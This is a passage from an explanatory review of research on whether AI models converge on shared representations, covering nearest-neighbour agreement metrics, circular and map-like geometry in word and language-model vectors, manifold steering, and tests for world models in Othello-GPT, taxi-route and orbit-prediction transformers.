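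Shi and colleagues attribute the fall partly to scale, since a fixed k covers shorter distances in a larger collection. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs, they found that the median score for image–text pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The typical slope for pairs of vision models implies that their agreement also fell, by more than half. Agreement stayed almost constant only between language models that differed solely in their random seed. Agreement therefore fell more across modalities than within them, but the difference is one of degree.

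### Broad categories and fine details

Vision models may represent details that short captions leave out. To test whether this explains the gap, Koepke and colleagues paired photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories, with captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. Longer captions raised agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

With the longest captions, image–text agreement reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models under CKA, but only 51% to 58% under RSA. The RSA score was highest, at 0.75, with only the three strongest directions of variation in each model. Adding the weaker directions lowered it to 0.55. Those directions were not noise, because they improved each model's agreement with its own full arrangement.

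Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share broad categories but organise the details differently, though some of their figures don't fit such a simple division. Within single categories, RSA reached 77% to 85% of the level for vision models, about the same as when they compared only category averages (0.79 against 0.94, or 84%). Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how individual photographs compare with photographs from other categories.

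Koepke and colleagues also tested images and captions that don't match one to one, using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each real caption. As they added more versions in one modality, the mutual-neighbour score fell, even when they counted any version of the right item as a match. With many pictures of one caption, a picture's nearest neighbours are other pictures of the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours must be different captions. This difference in density lowers the score whether or not the models have become less alike. The researchers consider this a flaw in the measure rather than evidence against convergence.

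### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues checked whether the link between ability and agreement holds for newer models, using the original Wikipedia items and a larger set of 55 language models. They measured how well the older models' trend line predicted the newer ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, agreement seemed to level off, and R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. A negative value means the line predicted worse than the newer models' average would have. When they measured ability by text prediction or everyday common sense, the old trend partly continued, with R² of 0.49 and 0.30 respectively.

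The captions may be part of the reason. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several sets of captioned images. They measured the language models' ability mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation between MMLU accuracy and agreement |
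|---|---|
| DOCCI: long, detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia: short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M: short and machine-written | 0.26 (not significant) |

Caption length alone can't explain the stronger trend, because the trend remained when a language model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions need to be clean and visually informative. The trend also depended on which ability was tested. The correlation on DOCCI was 0.73 for ARC, a test of science questions, but was not significant for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Knowledge of the world may do more than arithmetic skill to help a model group captions the way a vision model groups pictures.

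Both results can be true if agreement rises and then flattens. Koepke and colleagues asked whether new models follow an earlier trend, while Herbst and colleagues asked whether ability and agreement are correlated across a whole set of models. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and k = 10, so their results concern only the nearest 1% of items.

They also compared image–text agreement between separately trained models with agreement in other kinds of models. On DOCCI and on COCO, a set of photographs with short captions, separately trained vision and language models reached mutual-neighbour scores above 0.3. Pairs from the same modality reached about 0.5. Surprisingly, the image and text vectors of CLIP and SigLIP 2 scored lower than those of the separately trained models. A likely reason is that contrastive training compares images with captions, whereas the mutual-neighbour score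 compares images with other images and captions with other captions. A model can match images to captions well without arranging the two modalities in the same way. Doing well on one comparison need not mean doing poorly on the other, however, since Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent model built for searching images and text, had the highest image–text score.

### Shared relations without shared distances

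Gröger and colleagues compared the mutual-neighbour score, which is local, with global measures such as CKA. But CKA also depends on numerical similarities, while the mutual-neighbour score depends only on which items are related. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) added a global measure that doesn't require matching distances.

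The measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with model size.

The researchers then gave each shared link, whether between neighbours or in the tree, a weight of

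w = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / τ ),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ sets how closely they must match. At τ = 0.1, where a 10% difference in length cuts the weight to 0.39, agreement fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. At τ = 0.01, it fell to between 5% and 6% for both. Some fall is inevitable, because a 1% difference in length is now enough to cut the weight to 0.37. The more informative result is that agreement rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter.

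According to You and colleagues, this means that models converge on relations at both local and global scales, but much less on distances. Their claim about distances is better supported than their claim about global relations. Shi and colleagues note that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Such links made up about 88% of the shared ones in the model pairs they studied, so most of the apparently global result repeats the local one. The remaining links also matched more often than chance in most pairs, but they could not establish that this agreement increased with size.

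### Attributes as a source of agreement

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why neighbours match better than distances. They suggest that each item has a small set of attributes, such as "red", "round" and "edible", which don't depend on the model. Each model has its own direction for every attribute and its own weight for how much the attribute matters:

state = Σ (weight × attribute direction) + noise.

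An apple and a tomato share most of their attributes, so they should be close in any model with little noise and well-separated directions. Their exact distance depends on how much weight the model gives each attribute. A model that gives colour more weight than edibility will put a red ball nearer to both than a model with the opposite weights will.

To test this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of vision models, language models and models trained on both. For most pairs, the features agreed more than the original vectors did, especially when the models came from different modalities. Subtracting each model's average vector also increased agreement for every pair. In text models, agreement was higher for common words than for rare ones. It fell roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would if rare words had noisier vectors. This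 pattern held among single-token words and within individual parts of speech. But these models may have learned from much of the same text, so the result doesn't show that more data would also make image and language models agree more.

This account could also explain why agreement collapses in large collections, although Bangachev and colleagues did not test that. Few items in a collection of 1,024 share many attributes with an apple, but in a collection of 15 million, thousands of pictures may share nearly all of them. The order of the nearest ten then depends on weights and noise, which differ between models.

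Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that the co-occurrence argument of Huh and colleagues explains agreement in real models. A model's vectors usually have at most a few thousand coordinates, so they could reproduce a table of co-occurrences between billions of items only if that table had a very simple structure. The researchers know of no evidence that it does. The argument also assumes a fixed temperature, while models such as CLIP adjust theirs during training.

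### Which version of the hypothesis each result tests

Shi and colleagues order these criteria by strength. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every set of nearest neighbours and on the spanning tree. The reverse doesn't hold, since matching neighbours don't guarantee matching trees, and neither guarantees matching distances. Meeting a criterion therefore supports only that claim and weaker ones, while clearly failing it counts against every stronger claim.

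In their idealised argument, Huh and colleagues predict the strongest kind of agreement, the same kernel, but their main evidence concerns one of the weakest, a partial overlap of the nearest 1% of items. Results from Herbst and colleagues and from Gröger and colleagues support this weak version. The results for 15 million items count against the claim that the image and language models tested already share one arrangement. They are weaker evidence about whether future models will, because the hypothesis is about a trend. Koepke and colleagues found no such trend for the ten nearest neighbours among one million items, but they tested this only with the vision model held fixed.

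The mismatch in distances might be harmless if models put the distances in the same order and only stretched them differently. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting, where two learners with different contrastive losses end up with the same order but different distances. Real models, however, also seem to disagree about which items are farther apart. For 136 pairs of vision and language models, the researchers fitted a straight line between the two sets of squared distances, then allowed any curve that preserved the order. The curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than the line did.

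### What a comparison should report

The choice of items can change a score as much as the choice of models. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the vectors of four vision models to fit a common arrangement and measured how far the models differed on each of the 1,024 Wikipedia images. Image–text agreement was up to twice as high for the images on which the vision models agreed most as for those on which they agreed least. A report should therefore identify the items, the source and detail of the captions, and whether each image has only one caption. It should also give k and n, preferably with results for several sizes.

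The scores also depend on how the vectors are processed. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before rescaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues did not limit extreme values, the trend with model size in the BLOOMZ family reversed at middle depth, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the mutual-neighbour score. Even the result that survives calibration can therefore depend on a routine choice. Researchers should state how they processed the vectors and averaged over tokens, and whether they chose the layers in advance or searched for the best ones. If they searched, they should include the same search in the shuffled comparison and also report results at fixed layers.

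Interpreting a score also requires a low reference point, from shuffled pairs or untrained networks, and a high one, from models of the same modality. For example, Herbst and colleagues found a mutual-neighbour score of 0.143 between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B, using ten neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia items. The score expected by chance for a single pair of layers is about 0.01, and the best pair of layers from two vision models reached 0.538 on the same items.

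## Why months form a circle and cities form a map

For some families of words, researchers can describe quite exactly the arrangement that different models share. Language models place the months in order around a loop, with December next to January. They place years along an open curve. For cities, a linear probe can read latitude and longitude from the model's internal state for the city's name. These shapes appear in models with very different designs, and a 2026 theory derives them from how often words occur near each other in text.

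### Reading places and dates from a model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran about 187,000 names, titles and headlines through the Llama-2 models. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each and trained linear probes on these states to predict where a place is or when something happened.

The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. For each item, the proximity error is the share of other items whose predictions land closer to that item's right answer than its own prediction does, so random guessing gives 0.5.

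| What the probe predicts | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error when the region or period is missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
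| Dates of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Larger models did better, and more flexible probes added almost nothing. But a model can score well on the world map without representing location. Suppose it had only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could learn from its training labels to multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, then do the same for longitude. This would put every city at the centre of the right country, but the coordinates would be stored in the probe, not the model.

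The last column of the table tests this possibility by leaving out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. Errors for places rose but stayed below 0.5, though only slightly below it in New York. The probes put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, since features for regions that cross borders could have the same effect. The results for time are stronger. If the model had only an unrelated marker for each century, a probe could not place a century missing from its training data, but leaving one out hardly affected the error.

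They also looked for signs that the model uses this information. In the smallest Llama-2, one neuron's activation correlated with release dates at 0.77. Given a sentence about a famous song, film or book that ended "was written in 19", the model predicted a different decade when the researchers fixed this neuron at a different value.

### From word counts to a circle

The same shapes appear in word embeddings such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used this simplicity to derive the circle mathematically in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

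Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and let P_i and P_j be their separate probabilities. Training of this kind roughly fits the dot products between word vectors to the table

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

which is close to pointwise mutual information, the measure in Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence.

The derivation assumes that each entry in the 12 by 12 table depends only on the interval between the two months. This is roughly true in English Wikipedia, where January and February have about the same value as November and December. The value for months that are d apart is written C(d). Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a table is called circulant.

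The next step uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of 12 numbers, one per month, that changes only by a constant factor, its eigenvalue, when we multiply it by the table. A cosine wave with one cycle per year is an eigenvector of any circulant table with this symmetry. If we number the months m from 0 to 11, multiplying the wave by the table gives month m the value

Σ_d C(d) cos(2π(m + d)/12) = cos(2πm/12) Σ_d C(d) cos(2πd/12) − sin(2πm/12) Σ_d C(d) sin(2πd/12).

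The last sum is zero, because three months forwards and three months back have the same C but opposite sines. This leaves the original wave times a constant. The same steps work for a sine wave and give the same constant.

The main directions of the word vectors are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. One eigenvector gives every month the same number, but it disappears when researchers subtract the average month. If the waves with one cycle per year come next, the vector for month m is

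r (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

plus smaller components, where r is the radius of a circle.

Waves with two cycles per year come next if C falls smoothly as the interval between months grows. For example, with invented C values of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 for intervals of zero to six months, the eigenvalue is 2.34 for waves with one cycle per year and 0.70 for waves with two. The first circle's radius is therefore about 1.8 times the second's. The months go round the second circle twice a year, which bends the main loop into a saddle shape, like the edge of a Pringle.

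On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two months that are d steps apart is 2 sin(15° × d). January is 0.52 from both February and December, 1.41 from April, and 2 from July.

### Years and maps

Years don't wrap around, so their table isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues show that its eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest waves trace an open curve, and the faster ones add ripples to it.

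The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date. The probe adds up components of the vector, and a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. A single sine wave captures 61% of the variation in a steadily rising line, and ten waves of increasing frequency capture 94%. The direction the probe finds may therefore be a mixture of many waves rather than a separate date scale that the model has learned. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) accounts for this by fitting curved shapes directly, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on places and release dates.

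The evidence for maps is less exact. American states aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors numerically, assuming that co-occurrence falls with the distance between two states. The resulting patterns resembled those in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, but the researchers compared them only by eye. They also left out Gemma's leading pattern, which reflected how many tokens a state's name has.

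The theory covers models with one fixed vector per word, so its success with language models is still unexplained. The month of May shows how the two kinds of model differ. Its vector is out of place in word embeddings because "may" is also a verb, but in Gemma it moves back towards the circle in later layers if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

### Deleting the months' own statistics

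In the derivation above, the circle comes from how often months occur together, so removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table instead. They set the 144 entries for pairs of months to the value expected by chance and left the rest of the table for 25,000 words unchanged. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional vectors from the edited table.

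The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted values. The researchers left May out when they calculated the main directions, but that can't explain how the other eleven months kept their order.

The circle survives because many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year, which a text need not mention. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

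P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero and falls on both sides. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the interval between their peaks. The symmetry is no longer an assumption but a consequence of the hidden variable, and it applies to every seasonal word.

This also explains why the deletion has so little effect. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary, while the deletion always affects 144 entries, so the leading eigenvectors hardly change when there are many seasonal words. The vectors also have only 1,000 dimensions, which hold only the strongest patterns in the edited table, whereas 25,000 dimensions would hold every detail, including the deleted block.

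To check this explanation, the researchers made vectors from a table of only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs deleted, and the months still formed a circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months were in no clear order. It seems a model could learn the order of the months from text that never mentions two of them together.

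### Bach's chords and the night sky

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument from moves along the calendar to other groups of symmetries. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as all the rotations of a sphere. If every operation in a group leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the group determines which wave-like patterns the word vectors can contain, and the text determines only how strong each pattern is.

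They tested this on the 24 major and minor triads in 371 chorales by Bach. Here the operations are transposition, which moves all chords up or down by the same amount, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. The researchers averaged the entries that should be equal under this symmetry, and the averaged table explained 82% of the variation in the original. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

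The main pattern in the chord vectors was the circle of fifths, which musicians use to show how keys are related. The vectors matched the theory's prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The 82% figure is more informative, because the circle follows mathematically once the table has the symmetry. A small transformer trained on chord sequences also showed the pattern, with a similarity of 0.91, although the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

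In 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich gave language models prompts about which objects are near each other in the night sky, and found that the models' states for 188 stars and constellations encoded their positions on a sphere. To see whether text statistics could produce this arrangement, Storan and colleagues used four old star guides, totaling 131,000 tokens, to make vectors for 39 objects. They then rotated the result to fit the true sky.

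The mean cosine between an object's place in this arrangement and its true position was 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling the objects. The median was 0.68, so half the objects were within about 47 degrees of their true positions. For the 188 objects in Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, the mean was 0.92 and the median was 0.97, so half were within about 14 degrees.

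Storan and colleagues chose the four star guides from 24 astronomy books, keeping those in which objects close together in the sky showed a significant tendency to occur together in the text. This selection favours a match with the sky, so the 0.55 result shows only that some texts contain enough information to place stars roughly. A Wikipedia sample 130 times as long showed almost no correlation with the sky, because the names mostly had other meanings there.

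Storan and colleagues attribute the gap between the books and Mistral to the amount of text. In their simulation, 32 to 64 times as much star-guide text would be enough to close it. This is plausible for a large model, although the simulation assumes that the pattern fitted to the four books is exactly right.

### Text statistics and traces of the world

The later work suggests that a language model can learn both a huge collection of superficial statistics and a coherent representation of the world behind the text. Gurnee and Tegmark had framed their study as a choice between these two hypotheses. The star vectors come only from counts of nearby words, but the counts have this pattern because people who wrote star guides described neighbouring stars together.

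Goodfire argues that nearby months appear in similar contexts because the months really do form a cycle. That is reasonable, but the counts also reflect what people choose to write about. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Text can also encode the layout of a fictional place, as Louwerse and Benesh reported in 2012 for Middle-earth in *The Lord of the Rings*. A map in a model's states is therefore evidence that the text had a spatial order, but not that any real place has that order.

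These results may also help explain why separate models might agree. Bangachev and colleagues doubted that real co-occurrence tables are simple enough for vectors of ordinary size to reproduce. For months and years, a few waves capture most of the structure, so two models trained on different texts could learn the same circle if both texts have the same symmetry. But researchers chose these small families of words for their regularity, and most of the vocabulary may have no comparable structure.

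### Steering along a curve

The circle and the map describe how a model's states are arranged, but the model might not use the arrangement. Manifold steering tests whether it does by moving a state along the shape while the model runs. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly in a space of many dimensions.

In Goodfire's model of a car in a valley, moving a state along a curve moved the car smoothly, while a straight line garbled the image or made the car jump. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, explain how the experiment worked. An encoder turned each video frame into 64 numbers. The researchers collected these vectors from 100 runs, averaged them for each stretch of the valley, and fitted a smooth curve s through the averages, so that s(u) is the state for position u. They then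 compared two paths from state h₀ to state h₁ as t goes from 0 to 1:

straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

The circle of months helps explain why the two paths give such different results. The midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from all twelve months, while the midpoint of the path along the circle is April. Short straight moves cause much less trouble, since the midpoint between January and March is only 0.13 from February. This may partly explain why adding a fixed vector to a state often works. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern on artificial surfaces, where straight-line steering broke down as the curvature increased and a curved method remained stable.

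In the car model, the curve also folds back on itself, so states for distant positions can be close together. Straight-line distance between states had a correlation of only 0.06 with distance in the model's "behaviour", compared with 0.99 for distance along the curve. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, and weaker than the predicted images, because the researchers calculated the behaviour from the encoder's own vectors.

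Wurgaft and colleagues tested language models with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They moved the state at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B from one weekday to another. The probability passed through the intervening days in order on the curved path, but jumped between non-adjacent days on the straight path. In Goodfire's demonstration in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path even led to words that aren't days of the week.

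The researchers also measured how much the answers differed from those the model gives without intervention. For weekdays, the score was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

They then reversed the experiment by searching for states that would make the answers change in the natural order. The path they found followed the original curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the path had an R² of 0.77 and the straight line had 0.42. The search was limited to the 32 dimensions in which the states for this task vary most, but many other paths were possible within those dimensions.

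Fitting the curve requires knowing the order of the days in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the manifold from data without labels, which would be useful for concepts that have no obvious order.

Another experiment suggests that such shapes don't always come from training text. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 by 5 grid, then gave a model a long list of the words in the order a random walk visited them. The model's states formed a curved version of the grid. Moving a state along one dimension of this surface changed the predicted position along that dimension, with little effect on the other. The model must have learned the arrangement from the prompt, because the words were assigned arbitrarily. Karkada and colleagues hypothesize that language models work out co-occurrence statistics from the prompt itself.

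In all the language model tasks, the concept on the curve or surface is also what the model has to output. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they did not change any intermediate quantity, such as an object's shape when the model uses it to predict the object's weight.

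## Tests for a world model inside a network

Finding a map in a network's internal states isn't enough to show that it has a world model, because the network may have taken the map's arrangement directly from its input, or may never use the map. To settle such questions, researchers have trained small networks on a single domain whose rules they know exactly, such as a board game, a street grid or planetary orbits. Some tests of these networks examine their internal states and others examine only their behaviour, and the two kinds have given opposite results for the same network.

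### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world w is a living room, and a camera α turns it into an image x. The network turns the image into motor commands y in two stages, with an internal state z in between:

x = α(w), z = f₁(x), y = f₂(z).

Now let φ(w) be a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model of the world if a simple function g, usually a linear probe, recovers the same description from the internal state:

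g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

There are then two ways to find the robot's position on the floor plan, and both give the same point. A person can look at the room and mark the position, or the camera can take a picture, the network can process it, and the probe can read the position from the state. Real networks only need to satisfy the equation approximately.

Some trivial cases also satisfy it, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the input. They doubt that the maps of cities in language models have passed this test, because counts of neighbouring words already contain a rough linear version of these relations. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output. The circle of weekdays that Wurgaft and colleagues steered along would fail this test, because the day on the circle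 was also the model's answer.

A world model is "causal" if it helps determine the output. A state could hold a perfect floor plan that isn't causal, because the coordinates that encode it have no effect on the output of f₂. The standard example of a causal model is a single neuron in a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. Its activation tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and fixing it at 0 or 1 made the network write negative or positive text, respectively. A world model is "local" if it works only for some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that any world models researchers find in general-purpose systems will be local.

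This definition concerns only the current state of the world. In robotics and reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a system that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions, and the survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term this way. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition and proposes another formal framework.

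### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so the colour of a disc can depend on many earlier moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are filled from the start. The network received no information about the board or the rules.

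Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to tell from the network's state whether each square was empty, black or white. A small nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe, trained on a network with random parameters, was wrong about at least 25% of squares, so the board was not already easy to read from the move list. This is good evidence for the "learned" condition.

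To test whether the network used the board, the researchers adjusted its state until the probe's reading of one square changed. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers partly undid it. They then compared the N legal moves on the changed board with the network's top N predictions and counted the moves that were missing or wrongly included. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The average was lower still, 0.06, for boards that no legal game can produce. Since no game in the training data could have reached those boards, the network must have computed the moves from the altered state.

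Linear probes did much worse in that study, with error rates of at least 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same network by using probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. If s is +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and t is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a disc's colour is the product s × t (+1 for black, −1 for white). A linear probe can read s or t but can't multiply them, which is why the original linear probes did poorly at predicting colour.

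In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the test to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and finding very similar board features across the models.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point to later studies in which Othello-GPT relied on brittle rules of thumb as well as its internal representation of the board. They allow for this because a world model that satisfies the equations approximately may explain only part of what a network does.

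### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judged networks by their behaviour alone and argued that legal next moves are poor evidence of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. The only illegal move is dropping a disc into a full column, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

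Longer continuations are a better test of a world model. The network should accept the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state, a property called compression. If two sequences lead to different states, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other, which is called distinction.

Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with some noise to imitate traffic, or random walks.

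| Training routes | Next move legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm used real streets whenever it could, but the map still contained flyovers and streets labelled north-west that ran east. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

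Detours exposed the same weakness. The shortest-path model completed 99% of its routes legally, but only 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability, and 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still completed 51% of its routes when they replaced 75% of the moves.

Othello-GPT also did better when trained on random sequences. That version did well on both compression and distinction, while a version trained on about 112,000 championship games did poorly on both. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

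### A faithful map that sometimes fails

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal states of the random-walk taxi model and found an accurate map. They computed a direction for each intersection by subtracting the model's overall average state from its average state at that intersection. By comparing states with these directions, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

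The model also uses these directions to choose its moves. The researchers drove the taxi to an intersection one move from its destination, then changed the model's internal state to indicate a different intersection that was also one move away. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the correct move from the new intersection. When they used directions for random intersections instead, it did so in 8%. The model also represents the streets, though less completely. When the researchers set the state to indicate an intersection and then gave the model a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets.

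Two mechanisms then determine the next move. The direction for the current intersection favours moves that are legal there, and a circular "goal compass" favours moves towards the destination. When the researchers removed the compass, the model still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that a model with a good map produced such a bad one because its representations of intersections are crowded. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. If the signal for the current position weakens, noise can activate the direction for a different intersection, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal weakens most after 60 or more moves when the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Only 0.1% of the states in ordinary routes meet these conditions,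 compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map.

Most of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. The model can confuse two such intersections, still make a legal move, and then recover its position from the previous few steps.

The compression test is a poor measure of whether the model represents its current location. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. The model's states encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the long continuations.

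Their explanation is convincing but probably incomplete. If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should fix them. But strengthening it at one layer raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with detours from 63% to 72%. The explanation also applies only to the random-walk model. In the models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, the same method could reliably identify just 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. Those models represented direction but had no accurate map, so the original conclusion still holds for them.

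The remaining disagreement over the random-walk model is partly about what "world model" means. The model has a causal world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, but it fails the behavioural definition, which requires it to accept every legal route and no others.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network could also have a world model that is useful for only one task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving trained networks a small amount of data from a new task and examining how they generalised. If a network represents orbits using positions, velocities and masses, it should quickly learn other quantities that depend on them.

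They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were excellent. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of simply repeating the planet's last position. They then trained copies of it on 100 small datasets, in each of which the answer was a simple function of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The copies tended to give similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. In another test, the researchers trained the model to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

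F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The predicted forces were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law in all five samples when it was given predictions from a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses.

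The researchers gave the model two correct forces from every test system, which fixes the effect of the masses and leaves only the distance to work out. Without those forces, the test might have been unfair, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass when the sun is far heavier, so the model could not learn that mass by predicting orbits. The model also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

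Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose models from 2025. Each model received a planet's path and 10 of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other values were poor. The task required the models to recognise an unlabelled quantity, which is harder than applying a law they know by name.

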